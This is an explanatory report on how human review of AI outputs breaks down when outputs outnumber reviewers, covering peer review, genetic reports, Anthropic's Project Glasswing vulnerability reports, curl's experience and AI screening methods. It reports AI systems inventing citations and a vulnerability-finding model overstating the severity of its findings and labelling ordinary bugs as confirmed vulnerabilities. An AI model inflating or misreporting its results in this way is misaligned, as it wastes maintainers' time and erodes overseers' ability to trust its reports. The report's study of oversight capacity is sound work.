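Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions for testing AI, did not have to verify an answer's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. In 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory that builds AI for science, audited the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the official answers. The exam's makers later reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of answers in a sample from biology, chemistry and health.

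The short reviews were probably not the only cause. The exam kept only questions that leading AI models had failed. A question with a wrong official answer was very likely to pass that filter, because a model that answered it correctly would be marked wrong.

### Fluent text

There is less direct evidence that good writing causes reviewers to miss errors. Naito cites psychological research in which people tended to judge text true if it was easy to process. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment at the 2022 NeurIPS conference, a major AI research meeting, in which evaluators rated reviews more highly when experimenters had lengthened them without adding anything useful. In their own data from the 2026 ICML conference, an extra 1,000 characters was associated with a rating 0.2 points higher on a scale spanning five points.

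Rating a padded review highly is not the same as missing an error, and length is only a rough measure of polish. The sources in Chanda's experiment are closer to what a geneticist would face. An AI-written report comes with references that appear to support its conclusion, and the geneticist may recognise the papers without remembering exactly what they found. Opening them would often show whether they support the conclusion, but a tired reader is most likely to skip this part of the review.

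### Explanations, warnings and answering first

A common proposal is to have the AI explain its advice. In Jabbour's study, images showing which parts of an X-ray had influenced the AI reduced the harm from biased advice only slightly, from about 11 percentage points to 9, a difference that could have been due to chance. *AI Consilium* also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations increased physicians' agreement with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors.

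Chanda's results may explain why the benefit is limited. When the AI was right and the physician had been wrong, a source that appeared to support the AI's answer raised the chance of the physician adopting it from 34% to 77%. When the AI was wrong, apparent support was harmful. Explanations seem to make experts more willing to agree with the AI, which is good if it is usually right but doesn't help much with finding its errors.

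Warnings can make reviewers too suspicious. In experiments that Naito cites, people thought content labelled as AI-generated was less accurate, whether or not it was true. A geneticist who reacted this way would catch more errors but also question more correct reports, and each false alarm takes hours. Reminders to be thorough may do even less. The research organisation Cochrane found that emails reminding peer reviewers to check items on a reporting checklist probably have little or no effect on how complete the papers are.

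Schroter and colleagues gave two groups of reviewers different kinds of training, and neither group improved much. Cochrane concludes that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

Asking reviewers to reach their own judgement before they see the AI's is more promising, but Chanda's physicians all did this and still gave up some right answers. The experiment had no group that saw the AI's answer from the start, so it can't show how many more they would have given up without answering first. Recording the first answer also makes disagreements visible. If Chanda's physicians had sent every disagreement to a colleague, the colleague would have seen all 48 cases in which the physician was right and the AI wrong, but none in which both had made the same mistake.

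Answering first takes longer, though, because the geneticist has to work through the patient's records instead of starting from the report. If this raised the review time from two hours to three, the network could check about 17 reports a week instead of 25. Even if it caught every error in those reports, it would find slightly fewer errors than it does now by catching 70%. The network should probably use this method only for the reports that could do the most harm.

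### Less qualified reviewers

If there aren't enough geneticists, the network could ask other intelligent people to check reports with a search engine. David Rein and colleagues tested something similar in 2023 when they built GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Experts in other fields answered 34% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, even though they had unrestricted web access and spent an average of more than half an hour on each question.

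Checking an answer might be easier than producing one, since an AI report includes the reasoning and shows the reader where to look. But a non-expert knows less that could contradict a persuasive argument. Qualified reviewers are much more likely to be right, though even the experts got a third of the questions wrong, and Rein's team attributed some of those errors to slips that the experts recognised afterwards.

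Less experienced people can do well on narrower tasks. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* found that early-career researchers who had training and an online checklist tool identified inadequate reports of clinical trials more accurately than journals' usual process did. The tool helped them check whether a paper had reported what it should, which takes less judgement than deciding whether its conclusion is correct.

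The network could similarly have trainees or laboratory staff confirm that a report has copied the patient's symptoms correctly and that its references exist. If this saved the geneticist half an hour per report, the same 50 hours would cover 33 reports a week instead of 25. Somebody would still have to decide whether the variant explains the illness, and it would be a mistake to record the trainee's check as a review of that question.

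### Invented references and AI-written reviews

References are among the easiest things in a paper to check, because anyone can look one up. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, scanned 4,841 papers with software their company sells. They confirmed 100 invented citations in just over 50 papers, each of which had gone through at least three reviewers. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, estimated that about one in twenty 2025 papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, contained at least two likely invented references.

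Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *GHOSTCITE* that only 604 of 56,381 papers (1.07%) at eight AI and security conferences had invalid citations. Their figure is lower than Russinovich and colleagues' partly because it covers 2020 to 2025, including years before chatbots were common, and partly because a team of 16 people spent about a month confirming the citations that software had flagged. Russinovich and colleagues relied on an automated pipeline and also counted citations that gave real papers substantially wrong author lists. The true share for 2025 is uncertain, but Xu and colleagues also found a sharp rise that year.

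The problem extends beyond those conferences. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them from the most recent meeting. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.5 million papers from several research archives and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 invented citations in 2025 alone.

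Most reviewers probably never checked the references. In a survey of 30 reviewers by Xu and colleagues, 77% said they did not check references thoroughly. Bad references in accepted papers are therefore weak evidence about whether reviewers can judge the research itself. NeurIPS suggested to Fortune (2026) that some authors may have given a chatbot a partial reference and asked it to format the rest, in which case the research could be sound. But a reader would be wrong to assume that three reviewers have checked everything in an accepted paper. In one test, Russinovich's software could scan references for about four cents a paper, so there is little reason to spend a specialist's time on them.

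Some reviewers also leave the reviewing to AI. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) ran Pangram's AI detector on reviews for the 2026 meeting of ICLR, another leading AI conference. The detector classed 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. Pangram sells the detector and so has an interest in the result, but when Emi ran it on ICLR reviews from 2022, it classed no human-written review as fully AI-generated. ICLR replied that reviewers were responsible for anything they posted, and that it would punish those whose reviews contained false claims or invented references.

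Banning AI in peer review reduces its use but doesn't end it. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some ICML 2026 reviewers to either a ban on all LLM use or a rule that allowed limited help, such as polishing text. Pangram's detector classed 48% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the looser rule. The two groups gave the same papers almost identical scores. This is mildly reassuring, but the trial did not measure how many errors the reviewers found, so both groups could have missed the same ones.

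### What a second reader adds

If two geneticists each find 70% of serious errors and their misses are unrelated, together they find 91%. Now suppose that, of 100 such errors, there are 20 that neither can recognise, perhaps because both learned the same outdated rule. To find 70 each, they must each catch 87.5% of the other 80. If their misses among those 80 are unrelated, together they miss about one of them, plus the 20 that neither can recognise, so they find about 79 of the 100. A third geneticist with the same training would add only about one more.

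A second reading also uses hours that reviewers could spend on an unread report. The table shows what the network could find with its 50 hours a week if it chose reports at random.

| How the network uses 50 hours | Reports read | Share of errors found in them | Serious errors found in an average week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reader per report | 25 | 70% | 0.88 |
| Two readers, unrelated misses | 12.5 | 91% | 0.57 |
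| Two readers, same blind fifth | 12.5 | 79% | 0.49 |

Geneticists find more errors by reading more reports once than by reading half as many twice. One geneticist finds 70% of the errors in a report, and a second, whose misses are unrelated to the first's, finds another 21%. A second reading is therefore worth more than a first reading of the best unread report only if an error in the report already read would do at least 3.3 times as much harm. If a fifth of errors are ones that neither geneticist can detect, it would have to do eight times as much harm. A second reading might be worthwhile for a few reports, such as those that could lead to irreversible surgery.

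Reviewers who don't know each other could still miss the same errors if they use AI to write their reviews. If ICLR's AI-generated reviews were spread at random and every paper had four reviews, about a fifth of the papers would have at least two AI-generated ones. Two reviewers who used the same model might then seem to agree independently when both had repeated its mistake.

A second reader with different training may therefore be more useful than one who finds more errors but has the same training as the first. In the invented network, a laboratory scientist who found only half the errors, but whose misses were unrelated to the geneticist's, would raise the share of errors found from 70% to 85%. A second geneticist, unable to detect the same fifth of errors as the first, would raise it only to 79%.

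## What happens when outputs arrive faster than they can be reviewed

### The capacity condition

If the hospital network wants a geneticist to check every report, it needs enough hours for all of them. Naito writes this condition as

V × L ≤ C,

where V is the number of reports, L the hours each one takes and C the hours available. The invented network fails it, because 40 reports at two hours each need 80 hours a week and the five geneticists have 50. Coverage is 50 ÷ 80, or 62.5%. If the geneticists pick 25 reports at random, they find on average about 0.9 of the week's two serious errors, so about 1.1 get through.

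Suppose the hospitals start sequencing twice as many patients. The 80 reports now contain four serious errors, but the geneticists still read 25 and find about 0.9 errors, so about 3.1 get through. Missed errors have nearly tripled, but a manager who counts only the errors that reviewers catch would notice no change.

The shortage is also why one reader per report finds more of the serious errors overall than two when the geneticists pick reports at random. With 50 hours, they find 44% of all the serious errors in the week's 40 reports if one geneticist reads each report they choose, and 28% if two read it independently. One reader per report is better at any detection rate. If one reader finds a share r of the errors in a report, two independent readers find r(2 − r), or r(1 − r/2) per reading, which is always less than r.

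The geneticists could instead read all 40 reports for 75 minutes each. Whether this is better depends on when errors turn up during a review. If each further hour removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, as in the model by Bartolucci and Vivo, and two hours find 70% of errors, the geneticists would find 53% in 75 minutes, compared with 44% if they read only 25 reports for two hours each. But a geneticist may need the first hour to learn the case. If errors turn up only in the second hour, the geneticists would find about 26% in 75 minutes. All 40 reports would still carry a geneticist's approval, but many of those approvals would be *nominal review*, meaning review that is recorded as done but was too brief or too poorly informed to find serious errors. If the network leaves 15 reports unread, it can at least tell the doctors which ones.

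### Why extra reviewers buy little time

An institution that can keep up today may not keep up for long. Naito assumes that the load, V × L, grows by a fixed percentage g each year, while hiring and training add about the same number of hours each year. The load is then multiplied by (1 + g)ᵗ after t years, and capacity by only (1 + at), where a is the yearly addition as a share of the starting hours. If s is the starting capacity divided by the starting load, the load catches up when

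(1 + g)ᵗ = s(1 + at).

For any positive g, the load eventually exceeds review capacity, because compound growth overtakes linear growth. Extra reviewers raise s, but the delay grows only with the logarithm of s. If the load grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise flat, doubling the number of reviewers delays the date by ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years. The delay is the same whether the institution goes from five reviewers to ten or from 500 to 1,000. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load would delay the date by only 11.4 years.

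Doubling its staff would give the genetics network less than 2.6 years of full coverage, because it starts 30 hours a week short. Ten geneticists would have 100 hours a week to review 80 hours of work, but at 30% growth the work would exceed 100 hours in about ten months. Adding one more geneticist every year would extend full coverage to about 16 months. Halving the growth rate to 15%, with no further hiring, would extend it to about 19 months. Naito therefore favours measures that slow growth, such as limits on how much each person may submit.

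The 30% is only an illustration, and Naito's simulations also use assumed figures, with volume growing by 10% to 27% a year and review time per item by 10% to 40%. At the midpoints of those ranges, the load grows very fast, by about 48% a year, and Naito acknowledges that there is no direct evidence on whether the time per item is growing at all. In these simulations, an institution that starts with its reviewers at most half busy, and responds only by adding review capacity, typically runs out of reviewer hours in year five. Naito also cites two real examples of fast growth in volume. Mathematics preprints on one large server, which nobody has to review, were up 33.5% in the first eight months of 2026 on the same months of 2025. Japanese patent applications reached 2.7 times the previous month's number in one month, which is too short a period to establish a trend.

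Naito's weakest assumption may be that AI can increase reviewers' capacity only by a bounded amount. If better tools made reviewers 30% faster every year, capacity would compound too, and a load growing at 30% a year would never overtake it. A bound seems reasonable for judging a patient's case, but less so where software can take over much of the check.

Naito's argument also applies only to fields where anyone can submit work. A hospital network decides how many patients to sequence, so it can keep its review load from growing. The people who maintain a free software project often can't, because anyone with an AI model can send them a bug report.

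### Queues, rework and lighter checks

Reviewers can fall behind even when they have enough hours on average. Bartolucci and Vivo model a team that takes tasks from a queue one at a time, with new tasks arriving at random moments. Queueing theory gives the average time a task waits before anyone starts on it:

average wait = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) ÷ 2 × average review time.

The first part is ρ ÷ (1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the team's hours that the work takes up. It is 4 when the team is busy 80% of the time and 19 at 95%. At 100% the formula breaks down because the queue never settles. The genetics network is at 160%, so if it released no report unread, its backlog would grow by 15 reports a week, or 780 a year.

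The second part depends on how much review times vary, since c² is their variance divided by the square of their average. If one reviewer is busy 80% of the time and every review takes two hours, a new report waits four hours on average. If instead nine reviews in ten take one hour and the rest take 11, the average review still takes two hours, but c² rises from 0 to 2.25 and the average wait rises to 13 hours. The 11-hour reviews fill 55% of the reviewer's working time, so a report that arrives while the reviewer is busy will probably arrive during one of them.

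AI-assisted work tends to vary in this way, because most drafts need only a quick review but a few contain an error that gets past review and takes a long time to correct later. In Bartolucci and Vivo's illustration, doing a task by hand takes about an hour. Reviewing an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts come back, and correcting each takes 2 hours 20 minutes on average. The AI route therefore averages 51 minutes, a saving of 15%, but variability (c²) rises from 0.10 to 1.25. If a task arrives every two hours, the average wait is 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. If nine tasks arrive every ten hours, the average wait is about five hours by hand and three with AI, because the team working by hand is so close to its limit that the time saved matters more than the added variability. The average waits are equal at about 0.76 tasks an hour.

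Correcting missed errors also reduces the time saved by skipping review. Suppose a missed error in a genetic report takes the geneticists 20 hours to correct. A checked report then takes 2.3 hours of their time on average, made up of two hours of review and a 1.5% chance of a 20-hour correction. An unchecked report takes one hour on average, because it has a 5% chance of needing that correction. Releasing reports unchecked therefore saves the network's geneticists time unless each missed error takes more than about 57 hours to correct, so the case for checking rests mainly on the harm to patients. Some errors also never return to the geneticists, because nobody notices them or another hospital corrects them. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that AI will look artificially cheap if an organisation doesn't count that work.

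The reviewers take into account the harm an error could cause, but as the queue grows they still require a higher chance of error before they check a draft. In the calculation where riskier drafts roughly tripled this threshold, the average wait also more than doubled. Errors in the unchecked drafts later return as corrections, which lengthen the queue. This can happen even when reviewers are diligent, so telling them to be more careful wouldn't solve it.

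AI can rescue an overloaded team, but only if review and corrections together take less time than doing the work by hand. Even that may not be enough. Suppose a geneticist without AI needs three hours to interpret a case, so that 40 cases take 120 hours. At 2.3 hours each with AI they take 92, which is a real saving but still far more than 50. If the AI route took one hour in total, the network could keep up by sending enough of its cases that way. The minimum share is the shortfall divided by the most that AI could save:

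(120 − 50) ÷ (120 − 40) = 87.5%, or 35 of the 40 cases.

The model has not been tested on a real workplace. It also treats all the reviewers as one team, although AI could easily take routine work away from junior staff and give senior staff more to check.

### AI-found software vulnerabilities

The best public record of such a queue comes from software security. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, in which its model Claude Mythos Preview searches important software for vulnerabilities, or flaws an attacker could use. Part of the project covers open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. The model flags possible vulnerabilities, and one of six outside security firms tries to reproduce each one and judges whether it is real and how serious it is. The maintainers then receive a private report and write a fix, called a patch. Some reports go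 to maintainers without the outside check.

Anthropic (2026) publishes the counts on a dashboard. The table compares the dashboard's November figures with May figures from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) and eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026). The number assessed in May is an estimate based on the number confirmed and a reported confirmation rate of 90.8%.

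| Stage (all severities) | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Assessed by people | about 1,900 (8% of candidates) | 6,376 (17% of candidates) |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (91% of assessed) | 6,009 (94% of assessed) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without the outside check | 1,129 (71% of reports) | 3,225 (63% of reports) |
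| Patched | 97 (6% of reports) | 629 (12% of reports) |

Between the two dates, the model added about 640 candidates a week and people assessed about 190. The share assessed doubled, but the number of unassessed candidates still grew from about 21,000 to about 31,600. Excluding those that went straight to maintainers, the firms would need almost three years to clear the rest at that pace, even if no new candidates arrived. Anthropic calls human triage the rate-limiting step.

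The 94% may not apply to the candidates nobody has assessed, because the firms did not assess a random sample. Anthropic first sends them the candidates that look most serious. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also defines the figure generously, including duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix.

The model also tends to overrate how serious its findings are. By May, people had assessed 1,752 candidates that it rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 (91%) as real but only 1,094 (62%) as high or critical. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found a larger gap in September among findings that both the model and the maintainers had rated. The model put 91.5% of them in the top two severity categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. When nearly every finding gets a high rating, the ratings don't help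 reviewers decide what to read first.

### VulnCheck's criticism

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, has followed the project since its launch. His November analysis, reported by Infosecurity Magazine (2026), uses the individual findings in Anthropic's public ledger rather than the totals on the dashboard. Of 7,349 entries, 1,654 (23%) were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419 (6%). Of the remaining 5,276, 217 (4%) were fixed, which is about 0.6% of all the candidates. Maintainers had received another 4,866 (92%) that the ledger did not show as fixed, and Anthropic had yet to report the other 193 (4%). Garrity concluded that the project was overwhelming maintainers with underwhelming findings.

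A duplicate report describes a real bug, so it can count as a true positive, but it takes up a reviewer's time and adds no new information. In October Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for them in bulk. The November dashboard shows 3,225, and Anthropic explains that it stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. Roughly a third of the reports may therefore have been repeats or mistakes, which the maintainers had to sort out themselves.

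The fixed count is weaker evidence because the ledger and the dashboard disagree. In September the ledger showed 202 fixes and the dashboard 421. By November the dashboard had gained 208 fixes and the ledger only 15. Anthropic reveals the details of a finding only after a waiting period, which may explain part of the gap, although Garrity suspects poor record-keeping. Even the dashboard's total of 629 is only 12% of the reports. That total is probably closer to the true number of patches than the ledger's, but it could be too low because maintainers sometimes fix a bug without announcing it.

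### Validating and patching are separate delays

More security firms could shorten the wait for validation, but they would not shorten the wait for a patch and might lengthen it. Naito argues more generally that a more accurate AI does not reduce the work of responding to its outputs, because every valid one needs a response. In May, several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly so they could design patches.

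The maintainers seem to have responded to the reports promptly. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* describes an analysis of the May figures by the security company Tuskira, which found that the median time to acknowledge a report was about five hours. But about 25 reports were arriving each day, compared with about 1.5 patches. The article calls all 1,596 reports verified, although by Anthropic's account 1,129 of them had skipped the outside check, so the maintainers were doing much of the validation too. From May to November the imbalance was smaller, at six to seven new reports for each new patch, partly because duplicates were removed.

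Maintainers also seem to have prioritised the worst bugs. By May they had patched 75 of the 530 reported bugs rated high or critical (14%), but only 22 of the other 1,066 (2%). Anthropic reported that serious bugs took an average of two weeks to patch. That average must leave out slow cases that were still unpatched, so it is probably too low.

Companies fixing their own code can move much faster than open-source volunteers. Anthropic reported that customers of its Claude Security tool had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and attributed the difference largely to volunteers having to work through coordinated disclosure. The companies' bugs may well have been easier to fix, but the comparison suggests that much of the delay in open source comes more from having few people and many steps than from the difficulty of writing a patch.

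Delay can also waste work already done. Garrity found 18 cases in which somebody had patched the bug before Anthropic reported it. Users also aren't protected by a patch until they install it. Tuskira estimated that getting from the private report to a working fix inside a large company takes three to five months, partly because the company has to test that the patch doesn't break anything else.

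### What the reports cost one project

The curl project maintains a data transfer tool that runs on perhaps thirty billion phones, cars, servers and other devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that the project was getting more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. The reports had become much better, but each one still had to be verified, and a real vulnerability needed a patch, a search for when the flaw first appeared and a written advisory. Stenberg was already working about 50 hours a week and thought he might soon have to cut back. Overload can therefore reduce review capacity as well as exceed it. The team later announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that it would accept no vulnerability reports in July.

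Mythos's first scan of curl, in May, listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the security team agreed that one was a vulnerability, of low severity. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug. The scan also described about twenty other bugs, with few false alarms. Curl is a hard test because other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months, which removed most of the easy bugs.

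In November curl got a larger batch from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that the project had asked to join. It sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The scanner labelled all 45 of its reports as vulnerabilities. Of these, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but only five (11%) were vulnerabilities by curl's standard. The second figure would have been higher earlier in the year, before curl raised its bar for a low-severity vulnerability. The distinction matters because vulnerabilities take priority over other work, including ordinary bugs. The maintainers had to examine nine reports for each vulnerability they confirmed.

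The completely wrong report would have been dangerous to accept, because it had the problem backwards and its proposed change would have introduced the vulnerability it described. Some of the other proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through a long report and write the fix. Eleven of the 41 real problems were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote about them. He said that no user had ever run into bugs like these, and that the curl project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

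Other projects have had similar trouble. According to an article on security coalitions in Infosecurity Magazine (2026), OpenSSL, which provides encryption for much of the internet, went from receiving about nine security reports and enquiries a month to about 70. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called Linux's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable". Many researchers were running the same AI tools and reporting the same bugs, so the number of reports can grow much faster than the number of distinct problems.

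### GitHub's advisory backlog

After a vulnerability becomes public, software users need an accurate notice, called an advisory, of which versions it affects. Staff at GitHub, a website that hosts much of the world's open-source code, check these advisories before they trigger automatic alerts. Help Net Security's *Vulnerability reports are arriving faster than GitHub can review them* (2026) reports that staff published a record 1,560 reviewed advisories in May 2026, compared with about 270 a month two years earlier. They still couldn't keep up, as private vulnerability reports through GitHub rose from a few hundred a week in January to more than 3,000 in most weeks of May.

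From mid-April, review times rose to about a week, and then to several weeks for a significant share of the advisories. In earlier years, according to Help Net Security's *In GitHub’s advisory pipeline, some advisories move faster than others*, GitHub had taken five days or less to review 95% of the advisories that maintainers created in their own projects' repositories. The work also varies from one advisory to the next, as Bartolucci and Vivo's model would suggest. A reviewer can approve a complete advisory in a few minutes, but a growing share need an investigation, for example when the maintainer's note doesn't match the code on which versions are affected.

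GitHub has kept up its checks despite the queue, whereas the model's reviewers would check less. According to GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records*, people still validate every reviewed advisory, and the company accepted longer waits because skipping verification would create many false alerts. The evidence that quality held is thin, consisting mainly of GitHub's own assurance and a steady rate of assigning official identifiers to vulnerabilities. Users also wait longer to hear about real flaws, but the choice makes sense for a database that feeds alerts to millions of projects, where one wrong entry wastes many people's time. GitHub has begun moving well-prepared submissions through sooner, which shortens the average wait but could leave a dangerous flaw with a messy report at the back of the queue. It also plans to rank reports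 by whether attackers are already using the flaw and how many people use the software.

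## Using AI to decide which outputs the experts read

GitHub can rank vulnerability reports before knowing whether they are correct, because it ranks them by how many people use the affected software. Another approach, called *screening*, is to have AI read every output, estimate whether it is correct, and send only some to the experts. This first check takes few resources but can be wrong. The best design depends on whether most outputs are right or wrong.

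### When valid results are rare

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 solutions to open problems and 20 of them are valid. Without a screen, experts read 50 solutions for each valid one. A screen should remove as many of the 980 invalid solutions as possible while losing very few of the 20. In October 2026, Nie and colleagues published OSVerify, a screening method that builds on their idea that judging a specific error is easier than finding one.

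In the first step, a language model looks for possible errors in the whole solution, then in each half and each quarter, always with the full text in view. False alarms are acceptable at this stage because a second step tests each proposed error separately. In that step, a model classifies each proposed error 16 times as not real, minor, or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The solution's score is the highest share of "serious" verdicts that any of its proposed errors receives. OSVerify rejects the solution if this score reaches a threshold.

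Splitting the task so that the AI scores one proposed error at a time seems to help a lot. When gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak OpenAI model, scored whole solutions to research problems, it ranked an invalid solution as worse than a valid one 68% of the time. When it scored single proposed errors, it ranked a serious error above a minor or imaginary one 90% of the time. A stronger AI model decided which errors were really serious.

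The number of expert reviews needed for each valid result is

1 + (1 − v)(1 − a) ÷ (v(1 − b)),

where v is the share of solutions that are valid, a is the share of invalid solutions that the screen rejects, and b is the share of valid ones that it loses. If a is 58% and b is 5%, then 19 valid and about 412 invalid solutions remain from the original 1,000, so experts read about 23 for each valid one. If a is 89.6%, they read about 6. At two hours per review, the cost of a valid result falls from 100 hours to about 45 or 13.

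The formula gives little weight to lost valid solutions. If the first of these screens lost 20% of them instead of 5%, the number of reviews would rise only from 23 to 27. Nie and colleagues therefore set a limit on losses first, then reject as many outputs as they can within it.

OSVerify was tested on three sets of solutions, with weak models chosen so that the problems would be hard for them. The comparison method, voting, asks the same model 16 times whether the whole solution is wrong. The table shows the share of invalid solutions that gpt-oss-120b rejected when it was allowed to reject at most 5% of the valid ones. The numbers in brackets show how many reviews would be needed for each valid result if 2% of solutions were valid.

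| Solutions | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with extra training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Putnam100 (university competition) | 38% (33) | 70% (16) | 90% (6) |
| Hard2Verify (competition-style, AI-written) | 69% (17) | 85% (9) | 83% (10) |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 36% (34) | 58% (23) | 62% (20) |

The estimate of six reviews therefore applies to competition problems, and the extra training used other problems from the same competition. For research mathematics, 20 reviews is a better guess.

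Even that may be optimistic, because the research set has only 35 valid solutions. Staying under 5% means wrongly rejecting at most one of them, and one in 35 is compatible with a true rate of about 13%. The researchers also chose each threshold using the same solutions they reported results on. In a fairer check, they set the threshold on 100 other valid competition solutions. OSVerify without extra training then rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions and 2 of 50 valid ones, which is reassuring. Voting, with its threshold set the same way, rejected none.

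Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify with stronger commercial models on 11 OpenAI preprints, each with a claimed solution to a central problem in its area. It found mistakes in all 11 that OpenAI's own models had missed, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions still held after the mistakes were fixed. Screening out every paper with a real mistake would therefore have rejected 11 valid results, so for long papers the list of mistakes may be more useful than the verdict. How much expert time the list saves depends on how many false alarms it includes, which the paper doesn't report.

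In another test, a separate AI system searched for proofs and OSVerify rejected failed attempts. Together they proved three open conjectures in relative Langlands duality, a theory that connects integrals of highly symmetric functions with special values of functions from number theory. One had previously been known only under extra assumptions. Human experts confirmed the proofs. We can't tell from these results how many valid proofs OSVerify rejected.

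Finding the valid proofs that the screen rejected would take a lot of expert time. In the example with 1,000 solutions, the screen that rejects 58% of the invalid ones rejects about 569 solutions in total, of which one is valid. An expert who sampled these at random would read hundreds of bad proofs to find it. A much quicker check is to mix proofs already known to be valid into the incoming solutions and count how many the screen rejects, although known proofs may be more conventional than the new ones that matter most.

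### When errors are rare

In the genetics network, where nearly all reports are sound, wrongly clearing a bad report matters much more than wrongly flagging a good one.

The safest way to use a screen is to decide which reports to read first. Suppose a screen flagged 58% of the faulty reports and 5% of the sound ones, rates borrowed from mathematics for illustration. It would flag about three reports a week, and these would contain more than half of the serious errors. If the geneticists read those three and spent their remaining hours on a random selection of the others, they would find about 1.2 serious errors a week instead of 0.9.

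The network could save more time if AI cleared some reports without an expert reading them. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) examines photographs of the eye used to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, a cause of blindness. Doctors had an error rate of about 5.5% and an algorithm about 4%. When the algorithm handled some photographs and doctors the rest, the rate fell to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the photographs, so leaving those to the algorithm freed doctors to give the harder ones several opinions. However, it is difficult to know in advance which cases are easy.

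### Certified auto-acceptance

*Auto-acceptance* means relying on an output without individual human review because it met a preset rule. In November 2026 Qiu and colleagues proposed a way for a hospital to test such a rule on its own patients before using it.

A small AI model takes the patient's history, orders tests and submits a diagnosis. The same model then rates, on a five-level scale, whether the evidence it has collected is enough to support a diagnosis. It does this without seeing the proposed diagnosis or the reasoning, so a persuasive but wrong argument can't raise the rating. The software turns the probabilities the model gives to the five levels into a score between 0 and 1. Asking the model directly for a probability worked less well because more than 60% of the answers were 1.0 or 0.95, which left no clear place for a threshold.

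The hospital next scores 120 to 300 past cases whose correct diagnoses it knows, and sets the threshold so that the top half would be accepted. It must choose that fraction beforehand, since searching for the most generous threshold that passes would favour a lucky one. Finally, it checks how many of the accepted cases were right. With m accepted cases and a share c of them correct, the hospital can be about 95% confident that the true share is at least

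[c + z²/2m − z√(c(1 − c)/m + z²/4m²)] ÷ (1 + z²/m), with z = 1.645.

The rule passes only if this lower bound, known as the Wilson bound, is at least 95%. If 147 of 150 accepted cases are correct, the bound is 95.1% and the rule passes. If 146 (97.3%) are correct, the bound is 94.2% and the rule fails. The formula is approximate and slightly lenient. A model with a true accuracy of exactly 95% would get 147 or more of the 150 right about 5.5% of the time, slightly above the intended 5%.

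If the rule fails, the hospital can run the model five times on each patient, use the consensus diagnosis and test again. If that fails too, clinicians review everything. Qiu and colleagues simulated this decision 200 times for each group of patients, with a different random sample of past cases each time.

| Patients | Correct among the accepted half, one run | Usual result |
| --- | --- | --- |
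| Seven common acute conditions | 98.9% | accept after one run |
| Acute abdominal pain | 96.7% | accept after five runs (99.0% correct) |
| All specialties | 55% | clinicians review every case |
| Liver cancer, full records | 98.9% | clinicians review every case in 72% of simulations |
| Liver cancer, radiologists' conclusions removed | 94.5% | clinicians review every case |
| Liver cancer, no imaging | 84.6% | clinicians review every case |

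The method worked best on the acute conditions, where it sent clinicians 85 of the model's 88 misdiagnoses. The model had misdiagnosed about 31% of the cases the clinicians received, compared with 16% overall, which should make it easier for them to stay alert.

The cases from all specialties were too hard for the model. Even when a much stronger model made the diagnoses, only 86% of the accepted half were correct, and the rule failed in every simulation after the researchers lowered the required accuracy to 90%.

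The failure on liver patients with full records is more interesting, because the model did well on them. There were only 120 past cases, with 60 in the accepted half, and a single error among 60 lowers the bound to 92.9%. A small hospital may therefore have to reject a good system because it has too few cases to prove that the system is good. Caution was also reasonable here because every accepted patient had the more common of the two cancers in the study, and a simple search for cancer terms in the imaging reports was as accurate as the model.

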